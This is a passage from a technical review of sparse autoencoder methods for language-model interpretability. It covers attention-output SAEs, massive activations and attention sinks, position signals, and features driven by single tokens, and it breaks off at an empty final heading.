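Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did much of the early work on this site in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, one for layer 6 of Google's first Gemma 2B, and one for the last layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer research model. They examined 30 randomly chosen features from each SAE and judged 60 to 97 percent interpretable in GPT-2 Small, depending on the layer, and 66 percent in Gemma. With samples of 30, any of these figures could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

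Three families of features appeared in all three models. Long-range context features respond to the subject of a passage, such as pets. Short-range context features respond to something more local, such as the current sentence being a question. Induction features respond to repetition. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the model can predict "B".

One induction feature in GELU-2L predicts "board". It activates on the second "black" in a text that mentioned a blackboard earlier, and it would do the same for any other token that "board" had followed. Because the current token can be almost anything, this is a very clear example of a context-driven feature. In a million tokens, the researchers found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the feature stayed off. They read all 68 and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because another token was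 a better prediction. They also found hundreds of similar features for other tokens.

Kissane and colleagues read the heads' outputs just before the output matrix $W_O$ and joined them into one long vector. Each stretch of a feature's decoder direction then belongs to one head. Writing $d_{k,h}$ for the stretch of feature $k$ that belongs to head $h$, they estimated the head's share of the feature as

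$$\frac{\lVert d_{k,h} \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_{k,h'} \rVert}$$

The researchers looked at the ten features with the largest share for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 percent of heads do at least two different jobs. This estimate depends on human judgment of which features are related, and the researchers say they may have missed some heads with a single job. They confirmed one case without the SAE. Head 2 in layer 10 seemed to copy digits and complete web addresses, and switching it off hurt performance on both tasks more than switching off any other head in that layer.

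The same method gave a possible answer to the old puzzle of why models have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of head 5.1 mostly involved longer matches, where "A B C" appears early in the text and "A B" appears again later. This suggested that 5.1 needs a match of at least two tokens, while 5.5 needs only one.

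The SAE suggested this idea, and the researchers tested it without the SAE by measuring attention directly. Their induction score is the average attention weight on the token that induction would predict. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 when more did, while head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one. The researchers then took real texts with long matches and replaced the second "A" with a random token, so that only "B" matched. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

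Attention outputs cause one practical problem for SAEs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the effective rank of activations, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. If $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the centered activations divided by the sum of all of them, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

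which equals $r$ when the activations spread evenly over $r$ directions. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 39 percent of the dimensions were enough to recover 99 percent of the attention output's effect on the model's loss.

An SAE usually starts with random directions, many of which point outside the space where attention outputs usually lie. Wang and colleagues examined the SAEs of *Llama Scope* (2024), a public set for Llama 3.1 8B, and found more dead features where activations had low effective rank, as attention outputs did in every layer. Starting the directions inside the space that the activations occupy and changing the optimizer cut dead features from 87 percent to below 1 percent in an SAE with a million features. Wang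 and colleagues call low rank a root cause of dead features but later concede that "the underlying causal mechanism is unresolved".

The output matrix $W_O$ causes much of the compression, so reading activations before it, as Kissane and colleagues did, should avoid part of the problem. But the SAE must then also reconstruct directions that $W_O$ shrinks to almost nothing.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

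An attention head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere, and in most models it attends to the first token. Researchers call a token used this way an attention sink. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that in GPT-2, the average share of attention on the beginning-of-text marker rises after the early layers and then stays high. Further training that made attention sparse reduced this share to about zero from layer 5 on, so a model can work without sinks.

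Sink tokens tend to have massive activations, with values in the thousands in a few dimensions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how these give attention heads a fixed target to attend to. The layer normalization before each attention block divides a token's vector by its overall size. Suppose a vector has 2,304 dimensions, with a value of 1,000 in one and values of around 1 in the others. Normalization divides everything by about 21, so the large value becomes 48 and the others become about 0.05. This nearly erases the differences between sink tokens, so their normalized vectors are almost the same.

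The SAE, however, usually reads the stream before this rescaling. A few of the vectors it reads are extremely long and nearly identical, and because its loss is squared error, they can dominate training.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, in ten models. In the middle layers, PC1 accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of all variance.

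This distorts the usual score, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

When $w_1$ is close to 1, the last term contributes little, even though it contains nearly all the information about words and their context. The researchers' SAEs for layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

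Their most extreme numbers come from Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs. For layer 18 of Qwen3-8B-Base, the SAE with 50 active features per token had a total FVU of 0.225. Outside PC1 its FVU was 20.8, so the error there was almost 21 times as large as the variance to be explained. The directions outside PC1 held only 0.9 percent of the variance, so their error contributed about 0.19 (20.8 × 0.009) to the total FVU.

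Delisle and Tan then removed the 0.82 percent of activations that were more than five times as long as the median. On the rest, the same SAE had a total FVU of 0.329 and an FVU of 0.337 outside PC1. The total FVU rose because most of the variance that was easy to explain had been in the removed activations.

Nearly all of the SAE's error of 20.8 comes from the 0.82 percent of activations that the researchers removed. Qwen Scope's developers had also left extreme activations out of training, so the SAE was being scored on a kind of input it had never received. A fair estimate of its error on ordinary text is about 0.34, still a good deal worse than 0.225.

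### What massive activations do to the features

Massive activations also affect which features an SAE learns. TopK limits the number of active features but not their strength, so an SAE can build one dominant direction in many ways by combining several features that point partly along it, and each training run does this differently. In layer 6 of GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal hurt the model most had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A researcher who picked the most important features to test for context dependence would mostly be testing features that each capture part of PC1.

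The problem depends on the model and the SAE design. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs also had it, but ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total strength did not. No SAE for the two Gemma 2 models had it either, where PC1 is less dominant.

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back after reconstruction. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5 percent of the 50 most important features then had a match in another run. Error outside PC1 fell by 34 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5 percent in the other models, so the main benefit is knowing which features to trust.

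A simpler remedy is to drop the first token of every text. Whether this works depends on the model, as Delisle and Tan's measurements of PC1's share of the variance show:

| Model and layer | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16, no beginning-of-text marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
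| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B, layer 12 | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 14 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In Pythia and Qwen, some later tokens also have massive activations, and the same happens in Llama when the text lacks its usual opening marker. Filtering by activation length catches these cases but can make the SAE's reconstructions worse. A GPT-2 SAE trained without the longest activations did slightly better than the standard one on ordinary tokens, but its total FVU on all tokens was 3.5 instead of 0.004. Inserting its reconstructions into the model gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. On Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering made results worse even on ordinary tokens. Anyone who filters should therefore keep the original activations at the excluded tokens when running the model with the SAE inserted.

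*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies another kind of outlier: dimensions that have a high average activation but vary little from token to token. These outliers coincide with dead features. In some protein and vision models, most features died under every setting the researchers tried, but they could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tested. Subtracting the average activation removes this constant offset but does little about spikes on a few tokens.

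### How much context to include

If a feature depends on text 800 tokens back, contexts of 256 tokens will never activate it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with the public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B that have 131,000 features per layer. Over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text, 15 percent of the features never fired when contexts were 256 tokens long. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, 5 percent never fired.

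A feature that never fires may need a longer context, or it may need a subject that the sample doesn't cover. When the researchers kept the contexts at 256 tokens but switched to the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1 percent of the features never fired, compared with a tenth before. The choice of texts made at least as much difference as the length.

SAEs seem to become moderately less accurate on text longer than their training sequences. The *Llama Scope* SAEs were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. On documents cut to 8,192 tokens, their error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The long documents came from a different source, so length may not explain all of the increase. These averages could also hide a few long-range features that fail completely.

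*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* provides some evidence that short contexts can be enough. Its SAE learns a coefficient for each feature that reflects how strongly the feature carries over between tokens. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, the median coefficient rose only from 0.122 to 0.151 as training contexts grew from 32 to 512 tokens. The researchers call the effect marginal, but the 95th percentile rose from 0.394 to 0.502, and features with high coefficients are the most relevant to studying context.

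Context length also changes the score through the attention sinks. Longer contexts have fewer first tokens for the same amount of text, so PC1 matters less. Delisle and Tan tested a public SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M on contexts of different lengths:

| Context length | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
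| 2,049 (packed) | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

The SAE is five times worse on long contexts when measured by the total, but slightly better outside PC1. The table also helps in interpreting Delisle and Tan's other results, since they mostly used contexts of at most 128 tokens, where sinks have the largest effect.

### Shuffling and packing

Training on activations in their original order would fill each batch with near-duplicates. With 1,024-token sequences, a batch of 4,096 activations would come from only four texts. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million. Such a group covers nearly a thousand texts, so a batch has about four activations from each. They guessed, without testing it, that a more thorough shuffle would not help much.

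Shuffling activations is a problem only if they lose the labels that identify their source text, position, and preceding tokens. Any later test of context requires this information. An SAE that takes several tokens as input also needs them in their original order.

Packing means joining short documents end to end to fill a long context. Unless the attention mask blocks it, tokens in the second document can attend to the first. A feature's activation on a recipe might then depend on the court ruling before it. This is harmless when studying how the model processes arbitrary text, but misleading when looking for features that track a document's subject. Packing also means that most documents don't start at the first position in the context, which changes where attention sinks appear.

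### A checklist before training

- Pick the site to match the question: the residual stream for what is available at a layer, the attention output for what the layer has just brought in, and the MLP output for what it computed from the two.
- Use contexts at least as long as the dependence being studied, and texts similar to those in the later tests.
- Plot the length of the activations by token and position, and record every exclusion.
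- Report reconstruction error with and without the dominant direction, and separately for early and late positions.
- Store the document, position and token with every activation before shuffling.
- In packed contexts, mark the document boundaries and either block attention across them or treat the joined text as the context.

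## Finding the position signal and setting it apart

A feature's activation on a given token can vary with the token's position, even if it doesn't depend on the content of the earlier text. For example, "bank" has a different activation at position 5 than at position 500, partly because of position alone. To find context-driven features, researchers need to know how much of an activation comes from position and how an SAE handles that part.

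GPT-2 adds position to the residual stream at the input. Rotary models do not, but position gets into their streams anyway.

### How position gets into a rotary model

Suppose an attention head gives every token the same score, and only the first token's value vector has a component along some direction, of size 10. At the second token, the head splits its attention equally between two tokens and adds 5 along that direction. At the tenth token it adds 1, and at the hundredth 0.1. The output depends on position even though the scores don't, because the causal mask lets each token attend to a different number of tokens. Later layers can then read position from the residual stream.

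The first token attends only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends only on which token it is. This makes it a good reference point. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B each use a fixed marker as the first token of every text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) compared eight prompts and found that the marker's activation was identical in all of them.

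They also measured how much absolute position affects attention scores. They predicted each head's scores from the distance between the two tokens, fitting a separate value for every distance, then checked how much the prediction improved when they included the tokens' absolute positions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of variance explained rose by 0.30 for the first five positions, 0.08 for the next seven and about 0.01 between positions 50 and 100. Most of the effect is therefore at the start of a text, where each new token produces the largest proportional increase in the number of available tokens.

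When the researchers removed the causal mask without retraining, the effect fell by 65 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and by about 90 percent in Mistral 7B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They attribute the lost part to the mask and the rest to position information in the residual stream. But attention scores are computed before the softmax, so the mask can affect them only through what earlier layers wrote to the stream, and the two routes are not really separate. The sizes are also uncertain. For Mistral, 12 percent of the effect survives in one of the paper's calculations and 50 to 90 percent, depending on the layer, in another.

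The position signal is difficult to remove. At one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, Ruscio and colleagues deleted the direction that best predicted position, and the signal's effect on attention scores fell by only 3 percent. Switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17 percent. Either position is spread over many directions, or later layers write it again.

### Splitting an activation into averages

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate position from the rest by averaging. Take $C$ texts with $T$ tokens each, and write $x_{c,t}$ for the activation in text $c$ at position $t$, at some fixed layer. Then

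$$x_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} x_{c,t}, \qquad \text{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} x_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \text{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} x_{c,t} - \mu$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the same for every token. The position part $\text{pos}_t$ is the average activation at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and the context part $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average activation over text $c$ minus $\mu$. The remainder $\text{resid}_{c,t}$ is what is left of the token's activation after subtracting these three terms.

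Here is an invented example with two texts and two positions, using only the extent of each activation along one direction:

| Text | Position | Activation | Global mean | Position | Context | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| A | 2 | 8 | 4 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 | +2 | −1 | −1 |

In text B, the activation rises from 2 to 4, which we can assume is purely the effect of position. Text A has the same rise plus an extra 4 at the second position, because by then attention has brought in information about the subject. This extra 4 is an interaction, since it occurs only with the right text at the right position.

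Without the extra 4 at the second position of text A, both texts would have the values 2 and 4, the global mean would be 3, the position parts would be −1 and +1, and everything else would be zero. Comparing these values with the table shows that the extra 4 was split equally, with 1 going to each of the global mean, position, context and the remainder. The averages therefore absorb some of an interaction, and the remainder holds only the part they can't express. For example, if many texts build up information about their subject as they go on, part of that build-up will appear in the position part.

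The remainder also contains everything specific to the current token, since the token is not one of the factors. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the remainder is not negligible and that they did not study it thoroughly. It probably contains most of the information about how "river" changes "bank". The context part is of limited use for this, because it averages over the whole text, including tokens after position $t$ that cannot have influenced the activation. It mostly reflects the subject of the text. If every text starts with the same marker, the method treats the marker's identity as part of the position signal.

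Even so, the averages show a clear difference between kinds of models. These results are for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, averaged over layers:

| Model | Source of position | Relative size of position part | Similarity of position and context parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vectors added at the input | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | a penalty on attention scores that grows with distance | 0.30 | 0.16 |
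| Llama 2 | rotary encoding | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The relative size compares the strongest direction in the position part with the strongest direction in the activations after removing the global mean. It is not a share of variance, and a few very long vectors could dominate it. For Llama 2, the relative size was 0.07 on Wikipedia text and 0.21 on code.

The last column is a cosine similarity, and random directions would give about 0.1. In GPT-2, position and context are therefore close to perpendicular. In Llama 2 they overlap more than random directions would, so deleting the position directions would also delete some information about context. The position part lies almost entirely in only about 11 directions in GPT-2 and 9 in Llama 2.

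In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of averages to trace how position information spreads. They continued training versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with different position encodings. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive position averages, but by the seventh layer every position did.

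Dong and colleagues then removed the position part of selected tokens inside the attention blocks. In the rotary version, doing this to the first four tokens raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.06 to over 1,000, while doing it to tokens 4 to 256 raised it only to 6.11. The model therefore depends on what the averages capture at the first few tokens. But when they removed both the position part and the global mean from the first four tokens, perplexity rose only to 12.28. One possible explanation is that the first tokens are attention sinks. With just the position part gone, they may pass an average token's value to every token that attends to them, while with both parts gone they pass on very little. If so, most of the increase in perplexity comes from disrupting the sinks, not from losing track of word order.

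### Position among the dense features

SAEs learn position features without being trained specifically to find them. Gao and colleagues trained several SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and the same two features were the densest each time. One activated more strongly later in the context and was active on about 40 percent of tokens. The other activated more strongly earlier, except at the first position, and was active on about 35 percent. The third densest feature activated very strongly on the first token and weakly, for no apparent reason, on many others.

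A feature's activation can't be negative, so a quantity that can be above or below its average needs two features, one for each side. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that dense features often come in such pairs, and that most features active on more than 30 percent of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Gao and colleagues had suspected that opposing pairs were a training failure, because one member of each pair seemed meaningless and might only be canceling errors in the other. Some pairs could represent the two sides of a quantity, and others could be training failures.

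Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features, which they define as those active on more than 10 percent of tokens, come from the data or from SAE training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that its dense features span. They then deleted this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Deleting the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, and training for longer did not reduce the number of dense features.

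This is good evidence that something in the activations produces dense features. It doesn't show that each one is meaningful, since a strong but uninterpretable signal would give the same result. It is also weak evidence about position, because layer 25 is the model's last layer, where other kinds of dense features are more common.

The researchers sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes:

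- Position features follow the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole context. The sentence and paragraph kinds are mostly found before layer 10, and the context kind at all depths.
- Meaningful-word features separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in". They are most common in the first few layers.
- Context-binding features stay active over long stretches of text and follow its current subject. They appear in the middle layers.
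- Nullspace features lie along directions that barely affect which token the model predicts, though some of them affect how confident the prediction is. They made up 40 percent of the dense features in layer 25.
- Alphabet features raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that start with a given letter. They are dense only in the last layer, where they made up 20 percent of the dense features.
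- Principal-component features are an opposing pair that mostly reconstructs the direction of greatest variance.

Together these classes cover less than half of the dense features. The researchers think some of the others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

To find the position features, the researchers projected each activation onto a dense feature's decoder direction and correlated the result with the distance from the last period, the last line break and the start of the context. They counted a rank correlation above 0.4 or below -0.4 as a match. The paragraph features did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted only for formatting, so these features seem to track real paragraphs.

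Context-binding features matter more than position features for the study of context, but a density filter would discard both. In layer 12, one opposing pair of context-binding features seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations toward one member of a pair or the other and had a second language model judge which member's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that worked best, 2 to 5 percent of the judgments were "unclear" when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. This suggests that the features' meaning depends on the document, though the researchers could not rule out a general meaning that nobody has recognized.

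### Added and rotary encodings in image models

The most direct comparison of the two encodings uses images rather than text. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that cut an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and treat each patch as a token. Four of its main models add a position vector at the input, and four use rotary encoding.

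In each model with added position, they trained an SAE on the residual stream entering the third block and looked for features that respond to particular rows or columns. In their main model, they found 20 such features among 3,840. Most covered one or two neighboring rows or columns, and together the 20 formed a coordinate system for the grid. A probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a patch's exact position from its activation, was right 99.7 percent of the time on the original activations. Its accuracy fell to 22.9 percent with the 20 features set to zero, but only to 99.1 percent with 20 random features set to zero instead.

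These figures come from SAE reconstructions. When Mannes and colleagues added the reconstruction error back, the probe's accuracy returned to between 57 and 93 percent, depending on the model. Much of the position information was in the part of the activation that the SAE had missed, so removing an SAE's position features is not enough to remove that information.

The features affect the models' output. Swapping them between patches of the same image lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than swapping them between patches at the same position in different images.

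The rotary models had no comparable features, but SAEs were also less reliable in those models because reconstruction alone noticeably changed the spatial structure of the activations. The researchers instead switched off the rotations in the first six blocks and restored them in the later blocks, which rebuilt 50 to 71 percent of the lost spatial structure. In the models with added position, later blocks rebuilt none of it after the researchers removed the position features.

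If rotary language models behave similarly, deleting position information at one layer will not keep it out of later layers, which would fit the 3 percent result from Llama. But the image models have no causal mask, and their rotary versions seem to use the edges of the image as a reference for position, where a language model has the first token.

### Position computed from the text

All of these methods define position by counting tokens, but a model may also need other kinds of position. In text with a fixed line width, for example, predicting the next line break depends on the number of characters since the last one. Because tokens vary in length, the model has to compute this number from the content and can't get it from the mask or the position encoding.

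*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Several heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for some number of tokens, which differs by head, and then spread their attention over more recent tokens. A head's remaining attention to the line break indicates roughly how many tokens ago it was. The head's OV circuit converts this into an estimate in characters, at about four per token, and corrects it if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Together, the five most important first-layer heads predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

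The researchers found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlap, and they get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between the two ranges. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and 95 percent of their variance lies in six dimensions. Deleting these dimensions hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

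The ten features approximate the curve well, but someone who saw them one at a time could easily miss that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax" on explanations made of separate features. Still, they had first tried to study the task with probes alone and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities to look for until they looked at features.

Their features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, so the result may not hold for per-token SAEs. T-Tech's follow-up, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, reports that SAE features in open models also respond to limited ranges of positions in the line, and that automatically generated labels often miss the features' role in counting.

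Song and Zhong's position averages would mostly miss the signal for the number of characters so far in the current line. At token 200, one text may be at the start of a line and another near the end, so the character count largely averages out across texts and ends up in the remainder. Gurnee and colleagues recovered the signal by averaging over tokens with the same character count, but this method requires knowing in advance which quantity to average by.

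### Keep, subtract or penalize

Keeping the position features is the simplest choice, and they use little of the sparsity budget. Gao and colleagues' two densest features were active on 40 and 35 percent of tokens, so together they averaged 0.75 active features per token, or about 2 percent of a budget of 32. The larger problem comes later, when a researcher comparing two texts mistakes a difference in a position feature for a response to their content. Correlating every dense feature with position, as Sun and colleagues did, catches most such cases.

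The second option is to subtract the position averages before training and add them back after reconstruction. This preserves the differences between texts at each position, whereas deleting the position directions removes everything along them. Subtraction needs a separate average for every layer and position, and no averages are available beyond the sampled length. Sampling error is a minor problem, because with 6,400 texts the error in each average is about one-eightieth of the spread between texts. But subtraction also removes any build-up of context that most texts share, and it leaves character counts and other computed positions in place. It makes the most sense for models like GPT-2. Rotary models have much less to subtract, and most of it may be at the first few tokens, which researchers often exclude anyway.

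The third option, a penalty on density, makes the SAE look cleaner without changing the activations. If no feature may be active on more than 5 percent of tokens, a signal present on 40 percent needs at least eight features, or it goes into the reconstruction error. The penalty also suppresses context-binding features along with position features. Sun and colleagues object to such penalties because many dense features correspond to real signals in the model. Their objection seems right for work on context, where the safer default is to keep the dense features and label each known position signal.

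## Training a per-token SAE to favor context over token identity

The current token interferes with the study of context more than position does. Its embedding usually leaves a strong trace in the residual stream, and ordinary SAEs use many features to represent that trace. Those features are mostly useless for studying context, because the text already shows what the current token is.

### Why common tokens attract features

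The SAE loss adds up the error over all tokens, so a pattern counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose "the" occurs 50,000 times in a million tokens, and a feature for it removes 1 unit of squared error each time. Another feature responds to a broken promise from earlier in a story. It applies to only 20 tokens but removes 10 units on each. The first feature saves 50,000 units and the second saves 200, so an SAE with room for one of them will learn "the". (These numbers are invented.)

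Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue in *Tokenized SAEs* that real training data has this imbalance for short phrases as well as single tokens. They found that many short phrases in OpenWebText occur millions of times more often than an arbitrary phrase of the same kind.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. An activation depends on all the text before it, and two texts rarely match for more than a few tokens. "Of the" acts as one very common training example only if its activations are similar regardless of what came earlier.

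To check this, Dooms and Wilhelm ran each vocabulary item through the model alone, after the beginning-of-text marker. Then, for each of about 38,000 prompts, they found the single-token activation closest to the prompt's last activation. More than 20 percent of the time, the match was the prompt's own last token or a variant that differed only in spacing or capitalization. This held at every layer they tested, even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Chance would give a tiny fraction of a percent. They also report high cosine similarities between full-context and single-token activations, but this is weaker evidence because all activations share an average component.

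The imbalance affects trained SAEs. In RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, the SAEs reconstruct the single-token activations of more common tokens more accurately and with fewer features. Dooms and Wilhelm interpret this as memorization. The problem is worse in one respect in larger SAEs, where each feature responds to a smaller set of tokens.

### How many features respond to single tokens

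At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, 76 percent of the RES-JB features activated on some single token with no other context. Some features activated on none of the 212,000 most common phrases of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found these features more semantically interesting.

The 76 percent is an upper limit on token-driven features, because a feature that responds to a lone token may also respond to context. For example, a feature for water might fire on "river" alone and also on "bank" when "river" came earlier. Dooms and Wilhelm found that for 66 percent of the features in this group, or about half of all features in the SAE, at least one of the lone tokens correctly predicted what activates the feature in longer text. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70 percent reconstruct common two-token phrases, with some features doing both.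 The 24 percent of features outside the original group are not necessarily all context-driven, since some may just need a rare phrase.

Reading the features gives a similar impression. Of the first 21 features in the layer 8 SAE, Dooms and Wilhelm classed 13 as responding to one token, such as "told", or a small group of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Three responded to two-token phrases, and only two seemed to depend on attention alone.

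A much stricter definition gives a very different number. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied 3.9 million features from six models, after an earlier version, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, had covered 3.5 million from five. They looked at the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly. To count as a single-token feature, it had to meet three conditions:

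- The second-strongest activation is at most 70 percent of the strongest.
- At least 60 percent of the 20 tokens are forms of the same word.
- The top token is a complete word, not a fragment.

In the RES-JB SAEs for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, only 364 of about 295,000 features qualified, or 0.12 percent. (The published figure of 1.48 percent divides the total for all layers by the number of features in one layer.) For the same public layer 8 SAE, the first definition gives 76 percent and the second gives one feature in 24,576. A feature for "weeks", "months" and "years" meets the first definition but not the second. Dropping only the complete-word rule raises the total from 364 to 4,227.

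Of the 364 features, 331 were in layer 0. This is not very surprising, because the RES-JB SAEs take the residual stream at the start of each layer as input. At the start of layer 0, no attention has taken place, so the stream contains only the token and its position.

### Single-token features by SAE family

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features were 46 times as common in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B as in Llama Scope's for Llama 3.1 8B. But their method relies on activation strengths, and Llama Scope changed these when it converted its SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU after training. For their causal experiments, the researchers used a second method that ignores activations. It selects features whose decoder direction is much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. Dividing their counts by the number of features in each set gives a much smaller gap:

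| Model and SAEs | Features aligned with one token | Share of all features | Layers with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 2,626 | 0.62% | 1–4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 4,574 | 0.56% | 5–9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 3,759 | 0.55% | 4–8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 2,872 | 0.27% | 1–4 |

By this measure, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B differ by a factor of two. Even these shares are hard to interpret, because the method only accepts features in the top 1 percent of their layer, so no layer can score above 1 percent. Cho and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found that six of them, all the same width, scored between 0.92 and 0.99 percent. They conclude that the design makes little difference there, but those SAEs were all close to the maximum score.

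### What deleting them does

Token features help an SAE lower its error, but dropping them may also discard information the model uses. Cho and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by subtracting a feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever it was active and running the rest of the model. They measured the change in the logit of the feature's token, the model's score for it as the next token before the final softmax. As controls, they deleted other features of similar strength. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE, deleting the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting the controls.

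The median change was −0.0024 for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, which lowers the odds of the token by about a quarter of a percent. For Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B, it was −0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31 percent.

The effect of deletions on the logit grew with depth. On Gemma 2 2B, deletions in the last quarter of the layers changed the logit 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in the first quarter. Early deletions disturbed the layers that followed far more than late ones did. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features support later computation, while late features shape the output directly.

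But a late-layer feature of this kind may have little to do with the current token. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output, so a decoder direction close to the embedding of "al" raises the probability that "al" comes next. One layer 22 feature in the study aligns with "al", but its automatically generated label is "the word et". It appears to fire on "et" and predict the rest of "et al." The method selects features by what they write, which in late layers can differ from what activates them.

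The same example shows how much the choice of SAE matters. At the same layer of the same model, deleting the "al" feature lowered the logit by 0.38 with the Gemma Scope SAE and by 2.72 with the BatchTopK SAE. In another test, the researchers deleted a feature and applied the output matrix at that layer to see how token ranks changed. Llama Scope features looked replaceable by this measure, since 96 to 98 percent of the tokens kept a rank within twice the original, compared with 62 to 71 percent for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. A controlled comparison of TopK and JumpReLU didn't explain the differences between SAE families, so Cho and colleagues suspect other parts of the training recipe.

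The model uses at least some token information, so it is better to represent this information outside the SAE's features than to discard it.

### A lookup table for tokens

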